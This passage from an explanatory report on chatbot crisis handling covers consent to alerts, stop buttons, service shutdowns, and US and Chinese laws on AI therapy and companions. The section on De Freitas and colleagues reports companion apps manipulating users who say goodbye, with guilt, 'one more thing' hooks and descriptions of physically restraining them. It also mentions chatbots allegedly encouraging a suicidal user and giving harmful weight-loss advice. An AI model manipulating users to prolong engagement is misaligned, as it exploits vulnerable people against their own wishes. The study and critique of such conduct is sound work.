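The law on therapists has a similar distinction between danger to others and danger to oneself. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a Californian appeal court declined to extend this into a duty to warn a suicidal patient's parents. A therapist must still take reasonable care of a suicidal patient, which may include telling somebody, but has more discretion over whom to tell and when.

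A company that knows of a danger nobody else knows about seems to have some obligation too. However, a therapist who breaks a confidence has usually met the patient, explained the limits of confidentiality at the start, and asked about plans and means of staying safe. OpenAI's reviewer has never talked with Ruth. The comparison with therapists therefore supports having a trained person talk to her more than it supports going straight to her sister. Wilcox similarly suggests that companies work with services such as 988 so that a trained human can join the conversation.

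### What crisis lines do without consent

Crisis lines already send help to some people who don't want it. Counsellors at 988 contact 911 about a small percentage of callers, and many of those people agree to it. According to Koko's app, police visits occurred in less than 1% of its cases.

Counsellors may send help against the wishes of only a small share of all callers, yet that can be a large share of the callers in most danger. Suppose one caller in 50 is at imminent risk, and counsellors send help against the wishes of one caller in 200, all of them at imminent risk. A quarter of the callers at imminent risk would then get a visit they had refused. At the same rate, 988's 7.4 million contacts a year would lead to 37,000 such interventions. These rates are invented, but they show why a service should publish the rate for high-risk callers as well as the rate for all callers.

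The effect on trust is harder to establish. Not wanting the police to come was the second most common worry on Koko's menu, and some people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues feared what would follow if they told a professional. Those answers measure fear beforehand, so they don't show whether people who have had an unwanted visit would contact a crisis line again. A crisis line can't easily find out by surveying them, because those who have lost trust are probably the least likely to reply.

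Even if alerts without consent help some people, they can do more harm than good if fear of them stops others from confiding. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people in danger confide in a chatbot each month. Its referrals get 200 of them to a person, and alerts without consent would add another 50. If the alerts made more than a fifth of the 1,000 stop confiding, fewer than 200 would reach a person, which is worse than having no alerts. Nobody seems to have measured what fraction of people would stop confiding in a chatbot for this reason.

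A service that keeps the power to intervene might drive away fewer users if it explained how rarely it uses that power. Koko's reassurance about the police was part of a package that increased reported use of crisis services, although the trial can't show which part helped.

### Three kinds of consent in three hard cases

| Case | Consent in advance | Consent at the time | No consent |
|---|---|---|---|
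| An adult who refuses | Supports an alert if she knew that a later "no" would not stop it | No alert, but the offer of a counsellor stays open | Only for immediate danger to life, after a trained person has tried to talk to her |
| A teenager with an abusive parent | Unreliable if the parent pressed her to link accounts | She chooses a safe adult | Emergency or child-protection services, never that parent |
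| A user in another country | Works if the contact knows where she is and can get help there | She gives her location and agrees to a local service | The provider may not know where she is or whom to call |

Suppose Ruth named her sister in the spring and now writes, "Please don't tell her." Her two wishes conflict, and Trusted Contact's published steps don't include asking her which one to follow. The provider could ask her at sign-up whether to alert her sister even if she objects at the time. If she has never named anyone, the provider should normally respect her refusal. A reviewer who overrides it based on some text will often be wrong, and other users will learn to say less if refusals are overridden.

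Automatic alerts are most dangerous for a teenager who lives with an abusive parent. Common Sense Media's testers played a 14-year-old who told ChatGPT that her abusive father would kill her if it contacted him. No alert came, so the test doesn't show whether a reviewer would have stopped one. OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian, and that parent finds out if she unlinks. It would be safer to let her name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, without telling the parent. Reviewers should also have to look for signs of danger at home before they send an alert. A legal duty to contact guardians, such as China's, needs an exception for homes where there is such danger.

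If the user is abroad, a provider that wants to call the police must first decide which police to contact. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raised this question about threats to others, asking whether OpenAI would contact the authorities where the user lives or where the company has its headquarters. The user's local police would be the obvious choice, but the company may need the user's permission to learn their location. Sending the local police could also make things worse, since attempted suicide is still a crime in some countries.

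A contact chosen in advance has an advantage here because she may know the user's address, speak the language and have a neighbour's number. But OpenAI's invitation gives the contact only the user's name and an email address or phone number, so Ruth would need to tell her sister the rest.

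## What should a stop button do?

An alert brings another person into Ruth's crisis. She may also want the chatbot to stop replying, perhaps because its messages make her feel worse or because she has decided to wake her sister herself.

"Stop" can mean several things. Ruth can leave through a user exit, or the provider can suspend the whole service. A time limit pauses the software after a set period, whatever she is writing about. In an AI-ended conversation, the model closes the chat, usually because of what the user has written. Many chat apps also show a stop symbol while the AI is writing, but it only cuts off that reply, and the user can still send another message.

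Time limits are the crudest of these controls because a timer measures only duration. Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 require companion chatbots to show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. A reminder at 1:40 in the morning would do Ruth little harm, but a lock could cut her off just after she had written that she cannot go on. A service with a hard limit should therefore lift it when the risk detector flags the conversation. The detector will miss some crises, so the lock screen should also show everyone a crisis line.

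### Halting "in a safe state"

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act covers stop buttons for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may or may not include a particular mental-health chatbot. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state".

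The clause gives this power to the overseers, such as staff at a clinic that uses the chatbot, and does not give Ruth a stop button. Article 14 also does not define a safe state.

It is usually obvious what a stop button on a machine should do. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires an emergency stop to be clearly visible and quick to reach, and to halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Turning off the power normally makes a saw safe because the blade stops moving, but some machines need a controlled stop, in which the power stays on long enough to brake the moving parts.

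A chatbot is different because the software is not the only source of danger. If it is giving Ruth harmful advice, switching it off stops that, but she still has suicidal thoughts and may now have no one to talk to.

Stopping a chatbot is more like stopping a lift than a saw. When the power fails, a lift stops safely but may have a passenger inside, so EU law requires emergency lighting and a two-way link to a rescue service that both work without the normal power supply. Likewise, a chatbot is in a safe state when the AI has stopped writing and the user still has a working way to reach a person.

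This argument rests on how the controls work, because no study seems to have measured how often a chatbot's silence harms people. Silence can also be the safer choice. The Shamblin family's complaint, for example, concerns a chatbot that kept talking.

### When a companion chatbot argues with a goodbye

A stop control is of little use if the chatbot talks people out of using it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye.

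Quite a few people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then a script sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, produced no such replies, so companion chatbots do not have to behave this way.

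No real users took part in the audit, although the paper's abstract describes these as 1,200 "real farewells". The 37.4% figure excludes Flourish's 200 replies, and including them lowers it to 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed for an answer or hinted that the user would miss something. About 13% described physically restraining the user. Only 3% ignored the goodbye, so a rule that just required chatbots to acknowledge a request to leave would prohibit few of these replies.

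To see whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study. Each participant sent a prepared farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply was worded differently in the two experiments.)

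| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

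All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The "one more thing" message worked by making people curious, while other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing their arm.

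The "one more thing" message kept people longest without noticeably increasing their desire to quit the app. A company that uses it may therefore lose few customers, so market pressure probably won't get rid of it. In another experiment, the message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so even new users may be susceptible.

The extra time was short, and the participants were paid volunteers whom the researchers had told to say goodbye. Someone in distress might react more strongly, or might close the app. But if Ruth has finally decided to wake her sister, a plea from the chatbot could delay her.

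### China's exit rule

China's new measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, prohibit at least some of these replies. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that Article 19 requires a convenient way to exit, such as on-screen controls, voice commands or typed keywords. When the user asks to leave, the provider must promptly stop the service and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

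An earlier draft had a similar rule, but only for "emotional companionship services". *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) points out that the draft did not define this term. The final rule covers every service within the measures. Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so it is less clear whether the rule protects someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot.

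Replying "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would seem to break Article 19, because it continues the conversation after the user has asked to leave. A single neutral "goodbye" would presumably be allowed.

Article 19 does not require a crisis number or anything else to stay on the screen after the user exits. A separate article requires the provider to intervene when a user's life is clearly in danger, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The measures don't explain how the two articles apply together when a suicidal user types "exit". The sensible reading is that the AI must stop writing at once, but the provider must still get help.

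### What a user exit needs

Ruth should always be able to see the stop button, even while the AI is writing or when crisis information fills the screen. In voice mode, she should be able to stop the AI by speaking. "Stop the AI" is a clearer label than a cross or "End session", which could also mean dismissing a clinician who has just joined. A provider can test this by asking users to stop the chatbot and then say what they think has happened.

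The AI should stop immediately, even in the middle of a sentence. Ordinary software should handle this rather than the language model, as with the status messages during a handoff. The app doesn't need a confirmation box, because Ruth can undo an accidental stop by pressing "Resume". Only a deliberate restart should set the AI going again, as with machinery. The app should not send her a notification the next evening saying that her companion misses her.

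Once Ruth has stopped the chatbot, it should not ask her a question, make an offer or express disappointment. This should apply to users at risk too. A crisis counsellor would try to keep a suicidal caller talking, but the counsellor can assess the danger and send help. If the chatbot doesn't stop, Ruth can still close the app, and she would then have no crisis number in front of her and good reason to distrust the other buttons. It is better for the chatbot to stop and for the last screen to show her how to reach a person.

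The screen that appears after someone presses stop should keep a crisis line within one tap and, if the service has staff, include a box for writing to them. Someone who lives with an abusive partner may need to hide the screen quickly, so there should be a way to do that.

Some users will assume that "stop" also means "delete". The screen should show whether the provider keeps the conversation and who can read it, and include a separate control for deleting it.

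It is harder to decide what the exit should do with pending alerts. If it silently cancelled them, a user who left because a reply felt cold would also lose the clinician who was about to help. Someone else who had picked up her phone could also cancel them. But if alerts continue without her knowledge, a phone call at two in the morning may frighten her. The exit should therefore leave alerts running and show her a message saying so. Whether she can cancel an alert separately should depend on what she agreed to when she joined.

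### Ruth types "stop"

Larkfield, the invented clinic service, has a clinician on call. At 1:40, Ruth writes that she cannot go on. Larkfield alerts the clinician and asks Ruth whether she wants someone to join. At 1:42, she types "stop".

A user who types "stop" might want the AI to be quiet, drop the question, or call off the clinician. Larkfield does not ask which, because that would prolong the conversation she is trying to end. It treats any message that consists only of "stop", or a Spanish equivalent, as an exit. It sends "I just want it all to stop" to the risk detector, because she may be talking about her life rather than the app.

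The stop button cuts off the AI's reply and replaces it with fixed text: "The AI has stopped. We alerted the clinician on call at 1:40. Nobody has accepted yet. We have kept your messages." The screen also shows buttons for 988 and 911, a box for writing to the clinician, a link to the privacy settings, and a "Resume" button below this text.

The clinician's alert stays open and now shows that Ruth stopped the AI at 1:42. The clinician should not take this as proof that she is in danger or as a sign that she feels better. If the clinician accepts at 1:43, their first message appears in the staff box with their name and role. Ruth can answer, decline or ignore it. If she writes that she wants to be left alone, the clinician has to weigh that against her earlier message and decide whether to phone her.

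If neither the clinician nor the backup accepts, Larkfield still calls the crisis centre at 1:46. The offer to connect Ruth appears on the same screen, without any message from the AI.

Ruth may have only wanted to end a breathing exercise, in which case she presses "Resume" and has lost a few seconds. But if the chatbot wrongly treated her "stop" as part of the conversation, she would be left arguing with software in the middle of a crisis. To test the feature, Larkfield's staff can type "stop" at every stage of a handoff and check that the AI writes nothing more and that the alert still reaches someone.

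### When the AI ends the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations in its consumer apps, mainly for the models' sake. Anthropic is unsure whether AI models have any welfare to protect, but as a precaution it wanted them to be able to leave persistently abusive exchanges. Claude was supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it had failed, or when the user asked. The user could no longer add to that conversation, but could immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

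Anthropic told Claude not to use this ability when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic described the feature as an ongoing experiment, so the details may change.

The exception is good, but it works only if Claude detects the risk. People in despair can be abusive, and someone might insult a chatbot for an hour without mentioning suicide. Claude could then close the conversation on a person the exception was supposed to protect. A crisis line on the closing screen would help, with almost no downside, even though most people who saw it would not need it.

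The Shamblin family wants nearly the reverse, with ChatGPT ending any conversation about suicide or self-harm. This would prevent the chatbot from encouraging a suicidal user, which is the harm the family alleges. It would also shut out a bereaved parent or someone describing a crisis from years ago. Users would soon learn which words end the conversation, and some would avoid them, making real crises harder to detect.

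Whether it is safer to stop the model or let it continue depends on how well it responds to suicidal users and what happens after the conversation ends. If a provider cannot trust its model in these conversations, it should stop the model and connect the user to a person, or at least leave a crisis screen open. If the model responds well, ending the conversation removes support without much benefit.

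### Switching off the whole service

A suspension affects users who did nothing to prompt it, and some will be in crisis when it happens. How much notice they should get depends on the reason for the suspension.

Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, needed to be stopped quickly. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew it in May 2023, soon after an activist published examples of its weight-loss advice. Users had no warning, but a delay would have exposed more of them to that advice. However, NPR reported at the time that the association was also closing its human helpline, so people were losing both the chatbot and the obvious alternative.

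Control over Tessa was also divided. A company called Cass ran the software and had added a generative-AI feature. The association said it had not approved the change, while Cass said the contract allowed it. The association could take Tessa off its website, but it said it did not know how the chatbot had changed. An organisation that offers another company's chatbot needs the power to switch it off and the right to be told about changes before they go live.

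Woebot's maker retired the app for business reasons on 30 June 2025, a date it had announced in advance. Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, told the health-news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements. When there is no emergency, a provider has time to let users save their exercises and to help those with recent crises find other care before the app closes.

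The withdrawals in China in July 2026 were much larger. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed features that let people create and talk to custom characters, including companions. Doubao has over 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, though only some of them will have used these features. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

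The companies controlled the shutdown here, but a legal deadline pushed them to act. Doubao told users that it was adjusting its product. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested that the companies wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on features that earned little. The measures ban virtual partners only for minors, but they also forbid services from inducing emotional dependence. A company might well decide that removing the characters was easier than proving that nobody depended on them.

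*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Doubao gave users 12 days' notice, announcing on 3 July that the function would end on 15 July. Qwen gave only six days' notice, announcing on 4 July that it would remove its humanlike and user-created characters on 10 July. The notices appeared inside the apps, according to Quartz (2026), so someone who opened Qwen once a week could have missed the warning.

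The two companies also treated stored conversations differently. Ma and Zhang report that Doubao's users could view and export their conversations until 15 October, when the company would permanently delete them. Qwen notified users that they would lose access to their characters' settings and earlier conversations.

Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users grieved and described an "emotional void". De Freitas and colleagues mention similar reactions when Replika removed its erotic role-play. These accounts do not show how many people were badly affected, or whether others were better off without their companions. The grief could support the regulators' concern about dependence, but it is also a reason to withdraw a companion gradually and to tell users where they can find human support, since the most dependent users will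 probably find a sudden ending hardest.

Article 20 of the Chinese measures requires providers to tell users before ending a service, or to publish a notice promptly if that is impossible, but it sets no minimum notice period. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and regulators can order a service to stop in serious cases. These rules sensibly allow a quick halt in an emergency, but Article 20 would apparently also let a provider end a service with six days' notice when there is no emergency.

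A provider can often make an urgent suspension less abrupt by switching off only the part that is causing harm. If an update causes Larkfield to give dangerous replies at midnight on a Saturday, the clinic could disable the AI and leave the crisis numbers, the staff message box and the alert system running. Someone on duty that night must have the authority to do this without waiting for a manager. They should also check the queue before changing anything else, because Ruth's alert may be in it.

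## What do laws on chatbots and AI therapy require?

Larkfield chose to phone a crisis centre when its own clinicians don't answer, but the law requires few such safeguards. None of the US laws in the table below requires a live person to reply when someone like Ruth writes that she cannot go on, and none sets a maximum wait. China proposed requiring a person to respond but dropped this from its final rules.

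From weakest to strongest, a law can require a provider to:

1. tell users that they are talking to an AI
2. refer users in crisis to a service such as 988
3. tell users how to reach a human professional
4. alert a relative or another third party
5. have a person take over the conversation.

A law can also reserve therapy for licensed professionals. This can keep a product off the market, but it doesn't cover what happens when a user is in crisis.

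### The laws side by side

Moen (2026), in *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted 18 laws in 16 states as of 25 October 2026. Six deal with AI therapy or mental-health chatbots and 12 with companion chatbots. The guide appears on the website of an app, Veisund, but includes only laws that Moen could read in an official text.

Other counts differ because they include other kinds of law. Chatlani reports in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* that the psychiatrist John Shumate and his colleagues had found 20 relevant laws in 11 states, out of 143 bills, by May 2025.

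The table draws on Moen for the laws on AI therapy. The details of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, come from *AB 1988* (2026), a bill analysis by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, Public Chapter 647 | Anyone advertising an AI system | Not to present the AI as a qualified mental-health professional | 1 July 2026 | $5,000 per violation, and people can sue |
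| Utah, HB 452 | Mental-health chatbots | Disclose that it is an AI before use, after seven days away and when asked. No selling of users' health information or messages | 7 May 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation, through the consumer-protection division |
| New York, companion law | AI companions | Disclose that it is an AI at the start and every three hours. Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day, through the attorney general |
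| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Disclose that it is an AI if users could mistake it for a person | 1 January 2026 | Users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, AB 3030 | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | Label AI-written clinical messages and tell patients how to contact a person | 1 January 2025 | Licensing authorities and medical boards |
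| Nevada, AB 406 | AI providers, schools and clinicians | Not to offer AI programmed to provide professional mental-health care, or imply that an AI is a therapist | 1 July 2025 | Up to $15,000 per violation, through the public-health division |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | Anyone offering therapy, and licensed clinicians | A licensed professional must conduct any therapy | 1 August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation, through the professional regulator |
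| Rhode Island, P.L. 2026 ch. 374, and Vermont's 2026 law | Anyone offering therapy | A licensed professional must provide any therapy | Rhode Island: 22 June 2026. Vermont passed its law the same month | Rhode Island sets no dollar amount |
| China, interim measures | Services offering continuing, human-like emotional interaction | Intervene when a user's life is in danger and contact a guardian or emergency contact | 15 July 2026 | Warnings, fines of up to 200,000 yuan and orders to stop the service |

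### Disclosure

Disclosure can stop Ruth from believing that a clinician is following the conversation, which might make her quicker to look for one elsewhere, but it does not connect her to a person. Tennessee's law, a single sentence about advertising, would stop a company from marketing its chatbot as a therapist, but it does not require the chatbot to do anything for a user in crisis.

Utah's law goes further by giving companies that file a safety policy with the state an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. The policy must include protocols for responding "in real time" to an acute risk of physical harm, which is the closest any of these US laws comes to setting a response time. But the policy is voluntary, the law doesn't define "real time" in minutes, and an automated message could presumably qualify.

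### Crisis referrals in California and New York

SB 243 prohibits a company from letting its companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the company must publish the protocol's details on its website. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

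California's law defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters and some voice devices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thinks general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can meet this definition. Singer and Sheehan describe both California's and New York's laws as somewhat ambiguous on this point, so a court may have to decide.

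Both laws require only a referral. If Ruth told a companion chatbot in either state that she was thinking of killing herself, a short notice with the 988 number could satisfy the law, even though few people may use it. Chatbots still struggle to recognize hints such as "I can't go on." New York requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, but neither law sets a minimum detection rate.

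From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The reports must include how many crisis referrals the company issued, but they needn't include how many users contacted the crisis service or reached a counsellor. A company could therefore report many referrals that nobody used. Also counting the users who clicked through would make the reports more informative, and companies could do this without reading anyone's conversations.

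The other companion laws that Moen counted also require a crisis referral and a notice that the user is talking to an AI.

### How to reach a human provider

California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, is the only US law in the table that requires telling patients how to reach a person in the health service itself. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must state that AI generated it and give clear instructions for contacting a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person. In a continuous online chat, the AI notice must stay visible throughout.

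If Larkfield were in California, the law would apply to its chatbot. It wouldn't apply to Character.AI, ChatGPT or a self-guided app with no connection to a clinic, the products least likely to have anyone on duty. It also exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed before the patient receives them.

The duty is narrower than it sounds, because an "employee" might be a receptionist and the law does not specify when anyone has to answer. A clinic could display the number of an office that opens at nine and apparently comply, leaving Ruth to wait more than seven hours. Still, the instructions help her reach people who may already have her records, which a national hotline can't do. A small amendment requiring the clinic to state its opening hours, and what to do outside them, would make the instructions much more useful at night.

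### Therapy for licensed professionals only

Illinois prohibits anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. That professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". According to Moen, Rhode Island copied this structure almost word for word.

Nevada bars providers from stating or implying that their AI is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, and from offering an AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental-health care if a person did it. Clinicians may not use AI in direct care, and schools may not use it as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. A state agency must publish guidance on finding care, getting free help in a crisis and using AI safely.

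Illinois and Nevada restrict some uses of AI for behavioural health, though Chatlani describes them as having "completely banned" it. Illinois, for example, lets a clinician use AI on recorded or transcribed sessions if the client has received written notice and agreed.

The bans restrict clinic-supervised chatbots the most. Larkfield could not operate in Illinois as designed, even with a clinician on call all night, because its AI communicates therapeutically with patients. ChatGPT does not claim to provide therapy and was not specifically programmed to, so Ruth could probably go on confiding in it in either state. If the bans push people from clinical chatbots to general-purpose ones, those users may have a harder time reaching a clinician. No one seems to have measured whether this happens.

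Lawmakers could close that gap by extending the bans. Miers and Yeh's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* describes a proposed New York bill that would bar chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals. The bill would be hard to enforce without also stopping chatbots from discussing a bad day at work.

Read strictly, Illinois's ban on using AI to detect mental states would also bar a clinician there from using Cerebral's message detector, CMD-1. The legislature probably did not mean to prohibit an alarm that summons a human, and a regulator might well read the clause more narrowly. An explicit exception for safety alerts would remove the doubt.

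There is still a reasonable case for these laws. Clinical chatbots have made dangerous mistakes, and nobody has shown that a generative one can treat people safely without supervision. Licensing also gives patients someone to hold responsible. But a licensing rule does not require a professional to be available when a client needs one, so a therapist in Illinois can comply fully and still have a voicemail greeting that refers callers to 988.

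California, which has a large technology industry, chose not to follow. Moen notes that its bill on AI therapy ended in a veto.

### A Californian bill with a human moderator

A California bill, AB 1988 (the PAUSE Act), would bring a person into the process. It went before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in April 2026. As introduced, it would work in two steps.

The first time a user credibly expressed an intent or desire to harm themselves or others, a companion chatbot would have to acknowledge the distress, encourage the user to seek human support, and show links to call, text or chat with 988. It would also warn the user that a second such message within 72 hours would suspend the conversation. After that second message, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do next. The moderator might end the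 pause, close the account, or notify a contact or the authorities, and would have to record the reasons.

The bill would require the company to judge messages in context rather than by keywords alone. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment, or give the user a diagnosis or a risk rating. The 988 links would stay on the screen during the pause, so the chatbot would stop in a fairly safe state.

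The moderator would not have to speak to the user, though. The bill defines a moderator as any employee or agent of the company who reviews the message and decides what happens next. The committee's account lists no clinical qualification for the moderator and no deadline for the review. Suppose Ruth writes at 1:40 a.m. that she wants to die and repeats it at 1:50. The chatbot would stop replying, possibly until an office opened in the morning.

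The warning could also teach people to hide what they feel. Once Ruth knows that saying it again will end the conversation, she has a reason to keep it to herself. The bill's author argues that a pause creates "a clear break" and directs people towards trained professionals. The charity Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsors the bill. A pause could well help somebody whose chatbot is making things worse. To protect other users, the bill would need to limit how long the review can take and require the moderator or a counsellor to offer to talk to the user.

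### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to override state AI laws and set up a national framework, Chatlani reports. An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked officials to draft legislation for Congress that would displace them. The order excluded state child safety laws from that proposal.

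That exception covers only part of the laws described here. California's requirement for reminders to minors every three hours would seem fairly secure, but protections for adults like Ruth could be less secure.

According to Moen, there was still no federal statute on AI therapy or companion chatbots as of 25 October 2026. Companies therefore had to follow state laws, and one that serves the whole country may find it easiest to apply the strictest referral rule everywhere. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how seven chatbot companies protect children, but an inquiry does not require companies to refer anyone.

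### How China dropped the human takeover

The most demanding rule appeared in a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published on 27 December 2025. Under Article 11, a provider had to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if it found extreme emotion or addiction. If it detected a serious risk to a user's life, health or property, it had to send prepared replies that comforted the user, encouraged them to seek help and told them how to get professional assistance. If a user clearly raised the possibility of killing or harming themselves, a person had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to promptly try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact.

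The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. In City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, the corresponding text is Article 13, which no longer includes the takeover.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the strongest duty | The user clearly raises carrying out suicide or self-harm | The user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as carrying out suicide or self-harm, or faces or has suffered a serious financial loss |
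| What the provider must do | A person takes over the conversation | Intervene with necessary measures, such as offering help |
| Whom it must contact | Guardian or emergency contact | Guardian or emergency contact |
| Who gives a contact at sign-up | Minors and elderly users | Users in general |
| Less severe distress | Prepared replies, with a route to professional help if the risk is serious | Replies that calm the user and encourage them to seek help |
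| Safety assessment | Covers human takeovers | Covers "intervention management" |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The drafters are unlikely to have simply moved the takeover duty elsewhere, because the safety assessment also changed. Under the draft, companies had to report on their human takeovers when they assessed the safety of their service. The final version of that article covers the detection of users in extreme states, emergency responses and intervention, but does not mention a person taking over. Latham & Watkins describe the same duty to intervene and make contact, and do not list a takeover. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) also reported a duty to "intervene in crisis situations".

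A provider may still have a person take over, since that would surely count as an intervention. It must also employ content-management staff in proportion to the type and size of its service, but it can apparently comply without any of them writing to the user.

The draft set no time limit for the takeover. Both versions require the provider to contact the guardian or emergency contact promptly, but neither defines "promptly" in minutes.

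Under China's final measures, the first person to speak to a user in crisis may be a relative. The draft would have involved the provider's staff as well as the family. The final text requires providers to collect contact details from more users but no longer requires them to supply a person who can talk to those users. If Ruth lived in China, her sister could get a call whether or not Ruth wanted it. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, by contrast, works only for people who choose to set it up. The Chinese measures require providers to protect users' privacy while identifying risks, but Article 13 has no exception for a user who objects or whose guardian is the source of the danger.

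The trigger has also widened. According to the translation, a provider must contact a user's family about either a threat to life or a serious financial loss. This might help an elderly person who is still being defrauded, but it could humiliate an adult who wants to keep the loss private. If the loss has made the user suicidal, the call might add to the danger.

### Why might the regulators have dropped it?

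The final measures don't give a reason for the change. Cost is an obvious possibility. Singer and Sheehan called the takeover a "striking and logistically complicated requirement" when it was still in the draft.

A companion service with ten million weekly users would need roughly 330 full-time counsellors, even if they were never idle, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for ChatGPT (0.15% of users a week and 53 minutes each). The share among companion users could be higher or lower, and the service would need more counsellors to cover the busiest hours. A large company could probably afford this, but a small one might have to shut down or remove the features that bring it under the rules.

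China could have kept the human takeover requirement for only the largest services. The measures already require a safety assessment once a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, so a similar threshold for takeover would have been easy to write.

The penalties are unlikely to make a company hire counsellors either. The top fine is about $30,000, and it applies only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. An order to stop its service would be a far greater threat to a company. App stores must also check that a service has completed its safety assessment before they list it, which gives the rules some force before anyone is hurt.

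Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars in China, also criticize the measures, arguing in the journal of Sun Yat-sen University that the test for who is vulnerable is too simple. The special protections apply to minors and elderly people, and Dong and Wang would also consider a user's mental condition. This would extend the protections to a 30-year-old with severe depression, who is now covered only by the general crisis duty. However, the provider would first have to find out about her depression, and she may have chosen a chatbot so that she wouldn't have to tell anyone.

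### A stranger in a private conversation

According to Singer and Sheehan, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected to the draft because a user may believe that a sensitive conversation is private, and the sudden appearance of another person could make the problem worse.

He is probably right about some users, since the participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey disagreed sharply about an immediate handoff. Ruth could feel spied on and close the app just when the counsellor most needs her to stay.

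The draft did little to prevent this. Article 11 did not require the provider to warn users in advance, ask their permission or introduce the person who took over. Article 16 required a prominent notice that the user was talking to an AI. That notice would be false if the provider left it on the screen during a takeover, and a user who sensed the change of tone might not know whether to believe it.

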